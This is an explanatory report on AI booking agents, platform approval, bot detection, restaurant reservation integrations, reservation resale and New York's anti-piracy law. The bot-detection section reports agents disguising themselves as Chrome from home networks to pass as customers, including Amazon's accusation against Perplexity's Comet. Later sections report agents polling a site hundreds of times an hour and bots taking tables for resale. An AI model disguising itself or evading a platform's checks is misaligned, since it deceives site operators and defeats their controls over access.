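# Platform-approved AI booking agents and unapproved bots

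## How software books for people, and what a platform's approval changes

A booking agent is software that finds and reserves a slot, seat or table on a person's instruction. If the person asks for a table for two at seven on Friday, the agent looks for a match, fills in the details, and either completes the booking or stops for a final confirmation. General-purpose AI assistants now do this too. OpenAI's ChatGPT can find and reserve restaurant tables. Muse, a personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud with its own web browser, which the user can watch as it works. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) lists a free version of Muse and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month.

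A platform is the business whose website or app takes the booking, such as OpenTable for restaurants, Ticketmaster for concerts, or an airline for its own flights. Some platforms have agreed to admit particular agents, called approved agents, by signing a contract, building a connection or publishing a rule that lets them in. Unapproved agents act on a customer's instruction without the platform's agreement, and the platform may turn them away. When tables or tickets are scarce, a platform that admits one company's agent and blocks another's may also be choosing, perhaps unintentionally, which customers get them. Whether approval gives some people an advantage over users of other agents and people who book by hand depends a good deal on how the software reaches the platform.

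### Two routes to a booking

An assistant can book through an integration, a connection the platform provides for checking availability and making bookings without operating the web page. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes the process for restaurants. The user names a date, time and party size, and ChatGPT shows open times from OpenTable, Resy or Yelp. The user picks one and confirms the details, and the reservation provider sends the confirmation email. ChatGPT may ask to share the user's name and email address with the provider, though Resy uses its own sign-in. Resy says its integration shows real-time availability beneath each restaurant's name and lets users book inside the conversation. Yelp opened its reservations and waitlists to ChatGPT on August 10, 2026, without disclosing commercial terms, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT gains Yelp table booking*.

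A platform keeps a great deal of control over an integration. It knows which company is asking, chooses which kinds of request to answer, and can close the connection. An integration can therefore offer less than the platform's website does. For example, a diner who wants to change or cancel a reservation has to go back to the provider, and some bookings that need a credit card finish on OpenTable's own site. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) counted more than 300 integrations in ChatGPT by March 2026 and reported that the partner companies had limited what the integrations could do.

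The other route is the browser agent, which operates the ordinary web page. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented an early one. Operator looked at screenshots of a page and then clicked, typed and scrolled, so the website did not have to build anything for it. It was trained to hand control back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles used to check that a visitor is human. OpenAI merged it into ChatGPT in July 2025. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that some browser agents read the page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot, and others use both.

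A browser agent uses the platform's website as any other visitor does and is shown the same times and prices a person would see on that page. The platform can treat the agent differently only after detecting that it is software, so detection matters a great deal on this route and hardly at all on the other.

Integrations have the platform's approval, since a platform has to build or open one before anyone can use it. Some browser agents have approval too. Operator, for example, is a browser agent, and OpenTable joined its preview as a partner and advertised the partnership in *Filling seats with smarter tech*.

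### How websites tell software from people

Websites used anti-bot defences, which are tests and filters meant to tell automated visitors from people, before AI booking agents existed. These defences originally targeted crawlers that copy pages and bots that commit fraud or buy up stock.

The mildest signal is robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists what automated visitors may fetch. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on agent credentials, calls it "a guide, not a rule", and it has no legal force of its own. A second signal is the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends with each request to identify itself, but software can send any label. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that seven published stable labels and the network addresses they use, so sites could check them. Six used labels like those of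 the Chrome browser and connected from home or local networks, which makes them look like ordinary customers. Amazon's court complaint against Perplexity, quoted by Educated Guesswork, accuses the company of passing off its Comet shopping agent as Chrome. A signed request, which carries a cryptographic signature showing whose agent sent it, is much harder to fake, but only operators that want their agents recognized will use one.

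CAPTCHAs sort visitors by what they can do or, for agents, by what they are willing to do. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) recorded Claude's Chrome agent refusing one type of CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts, and some agents built on Claude models cited safety guidelines against bypassing such checks. A CAPTCHA can therefore penalise better-behaved software, because it blocks agents that refuse to bypass it and may let through those that are willing.

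Behaviour checks look at how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Wang and colleagues built a mock website and had seven agents and 56 students use it to book flights, shop and post to a forum. Technical details of the browser were weak evidence, because several agents share the same browser. But the agents behaved differently from the students and from one another, and a classifier trained on behaviour detected all seven. The commercial bot detection from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, caught one. The test covered only one mock site and one vendor, but a site with a standard commercial filter in spring 2026 might not have known how many of its customers were software.

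Besides technical measures, a site has terms of service, the contract it sets for its users. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists typical clauses that ban bots, automated access and the sharing of login details. These clauses give the platform grounds to close an account or sue, but they don't block bots by themselves.

A failed booking does not show which of these measures caused it or whether anyone intended it. *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) gives three explanations for blocking: security, a filter that mistakes the agent for a scraper, and a deliberate ban. Even an approved agent can run into checks in practice. Muse did at Walmart, one of Meta's partners, and the company said the checks were not designed to stop Muse, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти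 блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026).

### Two permissions

A customer can authorise an agent to act for them, and a platform can agree to let it in, but either permission can exist without the other. Public argument about bots tends to confuse the two by assuming only two kinds of software, the approved agent and the scraping bot, a program that collects data or takes slots in bulk, usually for its operator.

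| | The platform has agreed | The platform has not agreed |
|---|---|---|
| **A customer has authorised it** | A diner books a Resy table inside ChatGPT | A shopper sends Muse to Amazon |
| **No customer has authorised it** | A restaurant lets OpenAI's crawler, OAI-SearchBot, read its site so that it can appear in ChatGPT's search results | A program copies a competitor's prices, or takes tables in bulk for resale |

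The upper right cell holds every agent that a real customer has sent to a platform that has not agreed to it, including platforms that have never considered the matter. This is a large group, and the phrase "approved agent or scraping bot" leaves it out. The same agent, acting for the same person, can also be in different cells on different websites. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reported that Amazon banned Muse while Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, welcomed it.

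W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft from the body that develops web standards, offers some support for treating this middle group separately. It defines a user agent as software that interacts with websites on behalf of its user, which includes browsers and AI systems that perform actions for people, and it requires such software to put its user's interests first. The draft is a work in progress that W3C's members have not endorsed. It sets out agents' duties to their users but does not require websites to give agents access.

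Pattison and colleagues complain that platforms often treat user-authorised agents indiscriminately as "malicious bots". They also concede the platforms' main difficulty, which is that a site cannot see a customer's instruction. An agent that logs in with valid details and does not identify itself looks the same as a scraper that has obtained the same details, and a reseller can always claim to have customers. The cases in the two right-hand cells are quite different morally, but they can be hard for a platform to tell apart.

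### Five tests for a privileged tier

A privileged tier is a group of users who do better because a platform has approved their agent. Advantages with other causes don't count. For example, an agent may save its user twenty minutes without depriving anyone else of a table, and a good agent may do better than a poor one for reasons unrelated to approval. Five tests identify the advantages that approval itself can give: reach, reliability, timing, stock, and price or eligibility. Each test must compare users of approved agents both with people whose agents lack approval and with people who book by hand.

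Reach means which sites work at all. On the web in general, outright refusal may be less common than recent headlines suggest. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested an agent that never tries to get past a bot check. It excluded nine websites, which accounted for 20 of the 300 tasks in a standard test, because at least half of the visits there ended at such a check. But a site that lets a bot load its landing page may still refuse it later. *Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) sent automated visitors to 2,000 popular websites and found that standard browser automation met more refusals on later pages than on the landing page, and a booking usually takes several pages. A broad sample of websites is also a poor guide to the few where people compete for scarce slots. A low overall refusal rate doesn't help someone who wants a particular restaurant or flight if the site they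 need refuses their bot.

Reliability is how often a booking goes through once the agent reaches the site. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 153 everyday tasks, including reservations, on 144 live websites, and intercepted the final submission so no real orders were placed. A person had already completed every task. The best model completed 33.3% of them, and anti-bot systems were a frequent obstacle. Newer models have surpassed those tested, so the percentage is out of date, but websites can still block a more capable model.

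How an agent connects to a site affects its reliability even when nobody blocks it. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated shops and had agents do the same tasks through the web pages and through a direct connection of the kind an integration uses. On filling a basket and checking out, agents with the direct connection scored 0.92 out of 1, against 0.77 for those using the pages. Across all tasks, they took an average of 62 seconds, against 291. The models date from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed. But the shops had no reason to favour either group, which suggests that a platform can give an approved agent a real advantage just by offering it a better connection.

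Those 229 seconds also matter for timing, meaning who gets to ask first. Most agents in the tests by Wang and colleagues finished within three minutes, but one took up to ten minutes to book a flight, slower than many people would be. An approved agent passes the timing test only if it learns of a release earlier than others or gets its request in sooner.

Stock covers slots that other people cannot see, such as tables that a restaurant holds back for one partner's users. An integration could supply these slots, which a browser agent cannot reach through the ordinary page. Price or eligibility covers lower fees and rules about who may use the approved agent. For example, ChatGPT's restaurant booking is open to eligible consumer plans but not to Business, Enterprise or Edu accounts. According to *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, 2026, The Verge), Yelp admits only agents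 that pay for its data licensing programme. A developer that pays this fee may well pass it on to its users.

If ChatGPT shows the same Resy tables at the same moment as Resy's own app, its users have better access to tables than people whose agents Resy turns away, but no better chance of getting one than someone with the app open.

### Ten tables and a hundred people

Suppose a restaurant puts ten tables online at nine in the morning and 100 people want one. Under first-come-first-served release, the first ten people to ask get the tables. If everyone is about equally fast, each person has a 10% chance, the same as in a random draw.

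If 20 of the 100 people have agents that always book before anyone booking by hand, those 20 get all ten tables. Each of them has a 50% chance of a table, and the other 80 have none. Because the number of tables hasn't changed, the agent users' gain comes entirely from the others. The 20 gain 40 percentage points each, or eight tables in total, and the 80 lose 10 points each, which adds up to the same eight tables. The advantage is larger when fewer people have agents. If only five did, all five would get a table, and the other 95 would each have about a 5% chance of getting one of the remaining five.

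If all 100 people have equally fast agents, each again has a 10% chance, and whatever they paid for the agents hasn't improved their odds. An approved agent that acts at human speed saves its user some effort but also leaves everyone's chance at 10%.

So far the advantage comes from speed, and approval matters only when it decides who may use a fast agent. Say 60 of the 100 have equally fast agents. If the platform admits them all, each of the 60 has a chance of about 17%. If it approves 20 and blocks the other 40, the approved users' chances rise to 50% and the blocked users' chances fall to zero, the same as for everyone who books by hand. The approved users' chances triple because the platform blocked their competitors, not because their agents became faster.

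Holding back stock for approved users can create a tier even when speed doesn't matter. Suppose the restaurant reserves two of its ten tables for a draw among the 20 approved users, then draws lots for the other eight among everyone still without a table. An approved user now has about a 17% chance of getting a table, and everyone else has about 8%. Batch allocation, in which a platform collects requests over a period and then assigns slots by lottery or priority, would remove the advantage of speed in the earlier cases but would not change this gap.

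## Restaurant tables through ChatGPT and Google

OpenTable has worked with OpenAI since 2023, when it supplied restaurant recommendations to ChatGPT through a plugin. Each recommendation linked to OpenTable's site, where the diner made the booking. By August 2026, diners could book through OpenTable, Resy or Yelp without leaving ChatGPT, and Google's search engine could look for tables on several platforms at once. People who use these approved assistants can reach platforms that block other agents. However, there is no public evidence that they see tables earlier than other diners, see tables that others can't, or get better places on a waitlist.

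### From Operator to booking in the chat

OpenAI launched Operator, its browser agent, on January 23, 2025, and said it was working with companies including OpenTable, DoorDash, Instacart, Priceline, StubHub, Thumbtack and Uber. At first, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use Operator. OpenTable, which called itself the first restaurant technology partner, gave "Book me a table for two at Beretta tonight at 7PM" as a typical request.

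Operator used OpenTable's ordinary website, so the main practical value of the partnership was probably that OpenTable would not block it. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* reported that Dan Shipper, an early tester, often found that Operator couldn't access other sites because they had blocked OpenAI.

Operator was slow even on platforms that had approved it. Platformer's reviewer spent 15 minutes getting bananas, seltzer and raspberries into a basket on Instacart, which was also a partner. This was partly because Operator ran in its own browser, where the user wasn't logged in to anything. Checking the price of an Uber took five minutes, compared with about ten seconds on the reviewer's phone. In early 2025, anyone competing for a scarce table would have done better without Operator, which required a $200 subscription. Browser agents have improved a great deal since then.

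Integrations inside the chat followed. Resy described its integration as part of an effort to find new sources of bookings for restaurants. Yelp first licensed its reviews, photos and business information to OpenAI. Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026) reported that deal on July 23, 2026, while PPC Land dates it to July 24. On August 10, Yelp added reservations and waitlists at restaurants that use its Guest Manager software. Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now help secure your spot at a restaurant* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had also partnered with Resy and OpenTable. According to OpenAI, OpenTable bookings work worldwide, Resy's work in the United States, and Yelp's work in the United States and Canada.

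Yelp's licence leaves it free to make similar deals with AI companies other than OpenAI. Resy has built an integration for Anthropic's Claude that also shows live availability and completes the booking in the chat.

A booking platform that wants to appear in ChatGPT also needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI's *Restaurant reservation conversion spec*, the technical rules for reservation partners, describes a beta test with approved partners, and other platforms have to apply. A small booking service could therefore want to let ChatGPT book its tables and still have no Reserve button beside its restaurants.

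### Google's search across platforms

Google built its version into AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, and first offered it to paying subscribers in the United States in 2025. By early November, US users of Search Labs, Google's programme for experimental features, could also test it, according to Hospitality.today's *Google's AI mode starts booking restaurant reservations* (2025). Labs users needed a personal Google account with Web & App Activity switched on, a setting that saves searches to the account. Later that month, Google dropped the Labs requirement for restaurants. It launched the feature in the United Kingdom and Canada on April 10, 2026.

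In the United States, AI Mode checks OpenTable, Resy and Tock, another reservation platform. PPC Land (2026) lists eight British partners: TheFork, SevenRooms, ResDiary, Mozrest, Foodhub, Dojo, DesignMyNight and OpenTable. Google's *Booking restaurants in Canada just got easier with AI* (2026) names OpenTable and Libro among the Canadian partners and adds that AI Mode searches restaurants' own websites.

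Among Google's partners in Britain, SevenRooms supplies hotels and expensive restaurant groups, while Dojo sells payment and booking technology mainly to small and medium-sized businesses. A neighbourhood restaurant can therefore appear in the same results as a hotel dining room. ChatGPT covers much less of this market because its Resy and Yelp bookings work only in North America. A ChatGPT user in London can book only through OpenTable, one of Google's eight partners.

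A booking platform listed by Google doesn't control how Google presents it. PPC Land recounts reports that in March 2025 Google replaced links to OpenTable and other booking services on some US restaurant listings with its own automated calling service. Google did not tell the restaurants, and some of them appeared to have no tables available. The current design sends diners to the platforms, but Google could change it again.

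### One table, three designs

A diner who wants a table for two at seven tonight can type the request into a browser agent such as Operator. The agent opens OpenTable's website, finds the restaurant and sets the date, time and party size. When the diner takes over to log in or enter a card number, Operator does not collect or take screenshots of what they type, according to OpenAI. Operator is supposed to ask for approval before it submits the booking, which OpenTable receives through its ordinary web page.

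Each booking platform that integrates with ChatGPT sends OpenAI a list of its restaurants in advance, with their names, addresses, map coordinates and phone numbers. When a diner names a restaurant, ChatGPT looks for the closest match in these lists and removes duplicates. When the diner presses Reserve, ChatGPT sends the restaurant's identification code to the platform, and the platform's own booking window opens inside the chat, where the diner checks the details and confirms.

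That code is the only information OpenAI's rules require ChatGPT to send. OpenAI recommends but doesn't require that partners also build functions to refresh the available times and make the reservation. In the minimum version, ChatGPT finds the restaurant, but the diner still books the table.

Google's AI Mode stops even earlier in the booking process. It splits the diner's request into several searches, runs them at the same time, and checks live availability with its partners. It then gives the diner a shortlist that links to each restaurant's page on the booking platform, where the diner finishes the booking like any other visitor.

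Other assistants use variants of these designs. Perplexity, an AI search engine, has a Reserve button in its chat, and OpenTable handles the booking, confirmation and any changes, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity can help you figure out where to eat*. In PYMNTS's *OpenTable Debuts AI-Powered Concierge for Diners*, OpenTable's chief technology officer says the company has also worked with Amazon on voice bookings through its assistant Alexa+ and has a link with Microsoft's Copilot.

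| Assistant | Platforms that have admitted it | Where the diner finishes the booking |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenTable, Resy, Yelp | In the chat, or on the platform's page |
| Google AI Mode | OpenTable, Resy and Tock in the US; OpenTable and seven others in the UK; OpenTable, Libro and others in Canada | On the platform's page |
| Claude | Resy | In the chat |
| Perplexity | OpenTable | In the chat |
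| Alexa+ | OpenTable | By voice |

Booking a table inside the chat may not work better than following a link. OpenAI used to let people buy goods inside ChatGPT, but closed that feature in March 2026. PPC Land reports that Walmart had found shoppers in the chat were a third as likely to complete a purchase as those who clicked through to its site. The comparison is loose because most table bookings involve no payment, but some people may still want to see the restaurant's page before they book.

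### Who holds the customer's data

In all three designs, the platform confirms the booking, keeps the record and handles any changes. The designs differ in what the AI company learns. Operator's screenshots pass through OpenAI's systems, except while the user has control. Users can delete their browsing data. With an integration, OpenAI handles the request and, if the diner agrees, passes on a name and email address, but the diner can't later look up or cancel the reservation in ChatGPT. Google learns what the diner was looking for, and the platform collects the contact details on its own page.

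Platforms have a commercial reason to keep this arrangement. In February 2026 OpenTable started an advertising business based on its reservation data, which covers more than 60,000 restaurants and 1.9 billion diners seated a year, according to PPC Land. If an AI company took the bookings itself and then passed them on, it would have the same data and could use it to sell advertising. Unlike OpenTable, it would also know which restaurants a diner had considered and rejected.

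Restaurants may end up knowing less about these bookings than either company does. Yelp's Guest Manager will show reservations made in ChatGPT, but Yelp hasn't said whether the restaurant will be able to tell that a booking came from ChatGPT. A restaurant would need that information to find out whether AI bookings led to more cancellations.

### What the platforms forbid other agents to do

OpenTable's July 2025 *Terms of Use* forbid diners to use robots, scrapers or generative AI to access, copy, search or monitor its services, "except as expressly authorized by OpenTable". The ban explicitly includes automated assistants that work through the user's own browser. OpenTable had approved Operator, which clicked through the same web pages. A real customer who used an unapproved agent would therefore break the contract, even if the agent made the same clicks as Operator.

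The ban is broader than necessary if its only aim is to prevent abuse. Other clauses already forbid reselling reservations, booking more than one table for the same mealtime, and putting an unreasonable load on OpenTable's systems. An agent that searches once and books one table for its owner does none of these things, but it still breaks the AI clause unless OpenTable has authorised it.

OpenTable argues that it has to act before damage is done. The company told Restaurant Dive that it is selective about integrations and refuses access to anyone who puts the platform's integrity at risk. It told Restaurant Business (*OpenTable will require restaurants to make it their primary reservations system*) that unauthorised parties had taken availability data, extracted information about guests and tried to replicate bookings. A blanket rule is easier to enforce than one that requires OpenTable to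 work out what each agent is doing, and guests have good reason to want their details protected.

OpenTable also said its direct competitors had encouraged some of the unauthorised activity, and it responded by requiring restaurants to use OpenTable as their main system for reservations and guest records from April 16, 2026. The Wolfgang Puck group, which uses several platforms, called this "extremely disappointing", and the Altamarea Group said that complying would mean rebuilding its reservation system. A policy that protects guest data can also make it harder for a restaurant to leave the platform, and it is unclear from the complaints how much of the unauthorised access came from diners' own assistants.

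OpenTable's terms also make users responsible for whatever their agents do, and don't distinguish approved agents from others. OpenTable suspends an account after four no-shows in twelve months, so an agent that books the wrong evening could contribute to its user's suspension. Such mistakes seem to be common. *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, said AI bookings were the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, such as a table for five when the party is two. Her reported remarks don't separate bookings made through approved assistants from the rest.

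Resy also punishes automated access. In 2023 it told The Star that it closed offenders' accounts, cancelled their reservations and blocked bot traffic (*Restaurant owners are fed up with reservation-hoarding bots*, 2023). In August 2026 it banned an entrepreneur whose AI agent had looked for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib in New York "hundreds of times every hour of the day" (Jackson, 2026, *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* that Resy has now banned bots outright.

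The entrepreneur was a customer who wanted to eat at the restaurant, so his agent belongs with the user-authorised agents rather than the bots that take tables for resale. But his case doesn't prove that Resy treats diners unfairly for using an unapproved assistant. An agent that checks hundreds of times an hour is a burden whoever sent it, and Resy might well object if ChatGPT did the same. A ban on someone whose agent had checked once and made one booking would be much stronger evidence of unfair treatment.

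Yelp admits agents only if they pay for its data licence. Neely says nobody knows yet whether this is a negotiating position, "a price list, not a principle", or an early sign that the web is splitting into sites that admit agents and sites that don't. Yelp's data licence with OpenAI came about two and a half weeks before the bookings, which is at least consistent with a price list. Neither company has disclosed the price, or whether OpenAI pays extra for reservations.

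Yelp has reasons to charge. Its restaurant and retail advertising revenue fell 10% to $102 million in the second quarter of 2026, while revenue from the part of its business that includes data licensing nearly doubled to $33 million, according to PPC Land. PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026) notes that Yelp gets more than 70% of its US web traffic from Google. Yelp is also suing Google for allegedly favouring its own local results. Payments from OpenAI make Yelp less dependent on advertising and Google. But a fee is a poor way to sort good agents from bad ones, because a large company can pay for an agent that makes careless bookings, while a small developer's careful agent is kept out.

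### Do approved assistants get better tables?

Compared with other agents, approved restaurant assistants clearly pass the reach test, one of the five tests for a privileged tier. A diner can book a Resy table through ChatGPT or Claude without risking their account, but someone who uses an unapproved agent can't count on that. Approved users gain no reach over people who book by hand, because anyone can open the same platforms in a browser or an app.

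Platform approval also stops mattering when a restaurant takes bookings by phone. Dave Strauss, co-owner of Bouchon Racine, a French restaurant recently named the best in the UK, answers the phone himself from 11 each morning. Faisal reports that Strauss asked one suspiciously realistic caller whether it was a bot, was told it was "an AI booking process", and told it never to call again. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) describes wider trouble with automated requests at British restaurants since Meta launched Muse in the UK in November. Each owner at these restaurants has to decide whether to deal with an agent, usually during a call.

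Reliability is harder to judge because the platforms haven't published how often bookings succeed by each route. In the simulated shops described earlier, agents with a direct connection did clearly better than those that used web pages, and the same may be true of restaurants. OpenAI warns that times and the Reserve button appear only when a supported platform has information for that restaurant. When they don't appear, a booking app or a phone call may still work.

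The timing test matters most for popular restaurants. Barmann tried to book Julius' Castle in San Francisco on OpenTable at noon on a Monday in November 2026, just as the restaurant released its tables. Every attempt produced an error, and within about 90 seconds a month of reservations was gone. He doubted that people had made all of those bookings by hand. He may be right, but thousands of people could also have been trying to book a newly fashionable restaurant at noon. Even if software took most of the tables, nothing suggests that it was approved.

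In a rush like that, an approved assistant might even slow a diner down. A ChatGPT user has to type a request, wait for the results, choose a time and confirm it in the booking window. Someone who already has OpenTable's page open can skip the first two steps. Google's users have to follow a link as well. These designs are useful for finding a quiet Thai restaurant on a Tuesday, but they don't seem built for booking a table before others can.

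Platforms try to keep out the agents built for speed. If "hundreds of times" an hour meant 300, the entrepreneur's agent checked for a table every 12 seconds and would have found a cancellation after six seconds on average. A person who checked once an hour would find it after half an hour on average, by which time someone else would almost certainly have the table. If Resy succeeds in blocking such agents, people who book by hand benefit as much as ChatGPT's users do.

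In the earlier example of ten tables and a hundred people, approval tripled some users' chances because the approved agents were fast and the platform had blocked other fast agents. The restaurant integrations are closer to the agent that works at human speed, which saves its user some effort but doesn't change anyone's odds. A platform could change the odds by letting an approved assistant watch for cancellations around the clock while still banning other agents from doing so. Resy and OpenTable have the means to do this, and the feature would be popular.

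In their launch announcements, Resy and Google promise live availability and convenience but don't mention tables set aside for their AI partners' users. Coverage of Yelp's launch doesn't mention any either. Companies often keep quiet about fees, but they would have good reason to advertise tables that diners could get only through ChatGPT, so their silence is fairly good evidence that no such tables existed at launch. It isn't proof, since the commercial terms are still secret and the platforms control what appears in their booking windows.

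OpenTable's own rules support the same conclusion. Under its terms, availability depends on what the restaurant provides at the time of the request. Its April 2026 rule also requires restaurants to list all their tables on its marketplace, which makes it harder to hold some back for a rival platform's assistant. OpenTable could still reserve tables for its own partners. ChatGPT's users might even see fewer tables than other people. If a restaurant divides its tables between two platforms and ChatGPT merges the two listings, a diner who sees only one platform's times could conclude that the restaurant is full.

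The same question applies to Yelp's waitlists, because a place near the front is valuable on a busy night. The integration lets ChatGPT users join a waitlist from the chat, and Yelp has not announced anything that would move them ahead of people who joined earlier by other means.

Access has become cheaper for ordinary diners. Booking through Operator cost $200 a month in January 2025, and by August 2026 reservation search came with eligible consumer plans. Google also expanded access from paying subscribers to a much wider public within a few months, though its November 2025 test excluded diners who didn't want Google to save their searches.

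### Tables for members and cardholders

Restaurant platforms give some customers better access than others, but so far the clearest examples involve memberships and credit cards. In May 2025 Uber detailed a partnership under which OpenTable would supply restaurant bookings inside the Uber Eats app. Members of Uber One, Uber's paid subscription, were to get priority access to the most sought-after tables, according to PYMNTS. Like ChatGPT, Uber Eats has OpenTable's permission to offer its tables, but with Uber Eats, subscribing to the partner improves a diner's chances of getting one.

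Credit card companies have sold similar advantages for longer. American Express owns Resy and Tock, which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why you suddenly need to look on OpenTable for reservations* (2024) described as the places to look for some of that city's hardest tables to book. Resy sets aside tables that only holders of certain premium American Express cards can book, and it gives those cardholders priority when it sends cancellation alerts. These privileges meet the tests for stock and timing, which ChatGPT's integration doesn't appear to meet.

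Such privileges are offered openly, and restaurants can find them attractive because the customers tend to spend more. But they leave fewer tables for everyone else, and the people who miss out are affected in the same way whether the tables go to cardholders or to users of an AI assistant.

A cardholder's privilege belongs to the person, so they can use it when booking by hand. It could also work through an approved assistant. Diners sign in to their Resy accounts when they book in ChatGPT, so Resy could recognise cardholders there and show them the reserved tables, although it hasn't announced that it does. For cardholders, this would only add convenience. Those who preferred an agent that Resy bans would have to book by hand to use a benefit they had already paid for.

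An AI company could also buy the privilege for its subscribers, as Uber did. OpenAI or Google might pay a platform to hold a few tables a night at popular restaurants for people on their more expensive plans. The booking window that opens in ChatGPT already belongs to the platform, so the platform could show different tables to different users without changing what they see before the window opens. Neither company has announced such a deal. It would give those subscribers an advantage over both people who book by hand and people with unapproved agents, and a faster agent would not help either group catch up.

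## Reservation resale bots and New York's law

4 Charles Prime Rib, the New York steakhouse where the entrepreneur banned by Resy wanted to eat, has attracted resellers for years. Columbia News Service's *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (2025) reports that on one day in May 2024, diners had 42 open requests for the restaurant's tables, with bids worth more than $9,000, on Appointment Trader, a website where people buy and sell bookings. Some sellers on such sites use bots that take tables as soon as a restaurant releases them.

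Resale bots are the clearest case of unapproved software, since they work for a seller, often before any diner has asked for the table. New York restricted reservation resale in February 2025, and seven other states have since passed similar laws. The test under New York's act, which doesn't mention bots, is whether the restaurant has agreed in writing, so the act's effect on a diner's own booking agent is hard to predict.

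### How the resale trade works

Appointment Trader, which Jonas Frey founded in 2021, lets people list bookings they already hold for sale. A diner who wants a table that nobody has listed can offer a reward, and other users, known as concierges, compete to book the table. Many of these concierges are bots, according to a New Yorker article cited in *AB 1640* (2026), a California State Assembly analysis of the state's bill.

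The site kept 20 to 30% of each sale. By its own figures, it had nearly 50,000 users at the end of 2024 and had handled around $7 million in reservation sales. 6abc's *Controversial new service promises coveted restaurant reservations, but it will cost you* reports an average sale of $80 to $100, which would mean roughly 70,000 to 90,000 bookings.

Some tables cost far more. The Independent reported a table for two at 4 Charles Prime Rib priced at nearly $1,000, and Hardy's *State lawmakers take aim at 'black market' restaurant reservations* mentions a customer who paid more than $2,000 in New Orleans around the 2025 Super Bowl. In March 2026, the site suggested bidding $1,733 for a good chance of a Saturday table at Kru, a Japanese restaurant in Sacramento, though nobody may have paid that. One college student made $70,000 in a year by selling reservations in New York, where he didn't live.

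Resale makes it harder to get a table by hand. Suppose again that 100 people want ten tables and are about equally fast. If bots take four tables and sell them to four of these people, the other 96 compete for six tables, and each has about a 6% chance instead of 10%. Bungalow, a New York restaurant, had up to 31 bookings resold a month. Diners phoned to ask why tables they couldn't find on Resy were for sale elsewhere for as much as $291.

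Restaurants lose money when a table booked for resale stays empty. Between October 2023 and April 2024, Resy found that customers it presumed to be bots or brokers failed to turn up four times as often as its users in general, and cancelled late twice as often. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *California Restaurant Reservation Antipiracy Act* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant that prepares 100 dinners for 50 bookings, 30 of which belong to a reseller who never finds buyers. The restaurant wastes food and its waiters lose tips. Some restaurants now ask for photo identification when people book, which inconveniences ordinary diners.

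### The case for resale

More people want to eat at New York's exclusive restaurants than there are tables, "and that's why there is a price", Frey says in hospitalityInside's *New York bans trade in table reservations*. He concedes that people who pay have an advantage, but defends resale by arguing that getting these tables used to take connections, and that $100 is a smaller obstacle for most people than not knowing the owner. Econlib argues that if price doesn't decide who gets a table, people compete in other ways, including begging and bribery, and that resale makes it more likely that the table goes to whoever values it most.

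He is right that something has to ration free reservations at a popular restaurant, and speed isn't obviously fairer than money. But resale prices are a poor measure of demand when the sellers' bots have helped create the shortage. How much people will pay depends on their wealth as well as how much they want the dinner.

Some restaurants charge for tables themselves. Dorsia, a members' app, gets its tables directly from restaurants and asks diners to commit to a minimum spend, which goes to the restaurant. The minimum at The Corner Store in New York is $250 a person or more on some days. Stephen Zagor, a former restaurant owner who teaches at Columbia Business School, told Columbia News Service that he would be flattered if someone paid four times the price to eat at his restaurant, but furious if he had never authorised the sale and made nothing from it.

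The restaurants' best reply is that they can allocate tables just as a market would by setting the price themselves, and can also choose not to. Vikas Khanna, Bungalow's chef, says he keeps his menu prices reasonable for a reason and would never let Appointment Trader sell his tables. The California Restaurant Association's *California State Assembly Passes Bill to Crack Down on Black Market* (2026) adds that resale often happens without the restaurant's knowledge. Guests who have paid a large fee may assume the restaurant charged it and expect a better evening than they get.

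The two sides also disagree about empty tables. Frey says that resale finds takers for bookings people can't use when their plans change, and that sellers place most of the tables they hold. Resy's figures are consistent with this. If 5% of ordinary diners failed to turn up, the rate for presumed bots and brokers would be 20%, so people would still use four out of five of those tables. The empty ones would still matter to a restaurant with thin margins. But Resy decides which customers to presume are bots, and if it treats missed bookings as a reason for suspicion, the comparison exaggerates the difference.

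### What New York's act covers

Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced on December 19, 2024 that she had signed the Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, promising an end to a "predatory black market" (Spectrum News 13, *Hochul signs bill on third-party restaurant reservations*, 2024). The law took effect on February 17, 2025.

Under New York's law, published in the New York State Senate's *Unauthorized restaurant reservations* (2025), third-party restaurant reservation services may not "list, advertise, promote, or sell" a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with that restaurant. These services include any website, app or other internet service that offers or arranges restaurant reservations and doesn't belong to the restaurant's owner. The penalty is up to $1,000 per restaurant per day. Weiss (2025) calculates in *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations*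 that a site listing seven restaurants without permission risks $7,000 a day.

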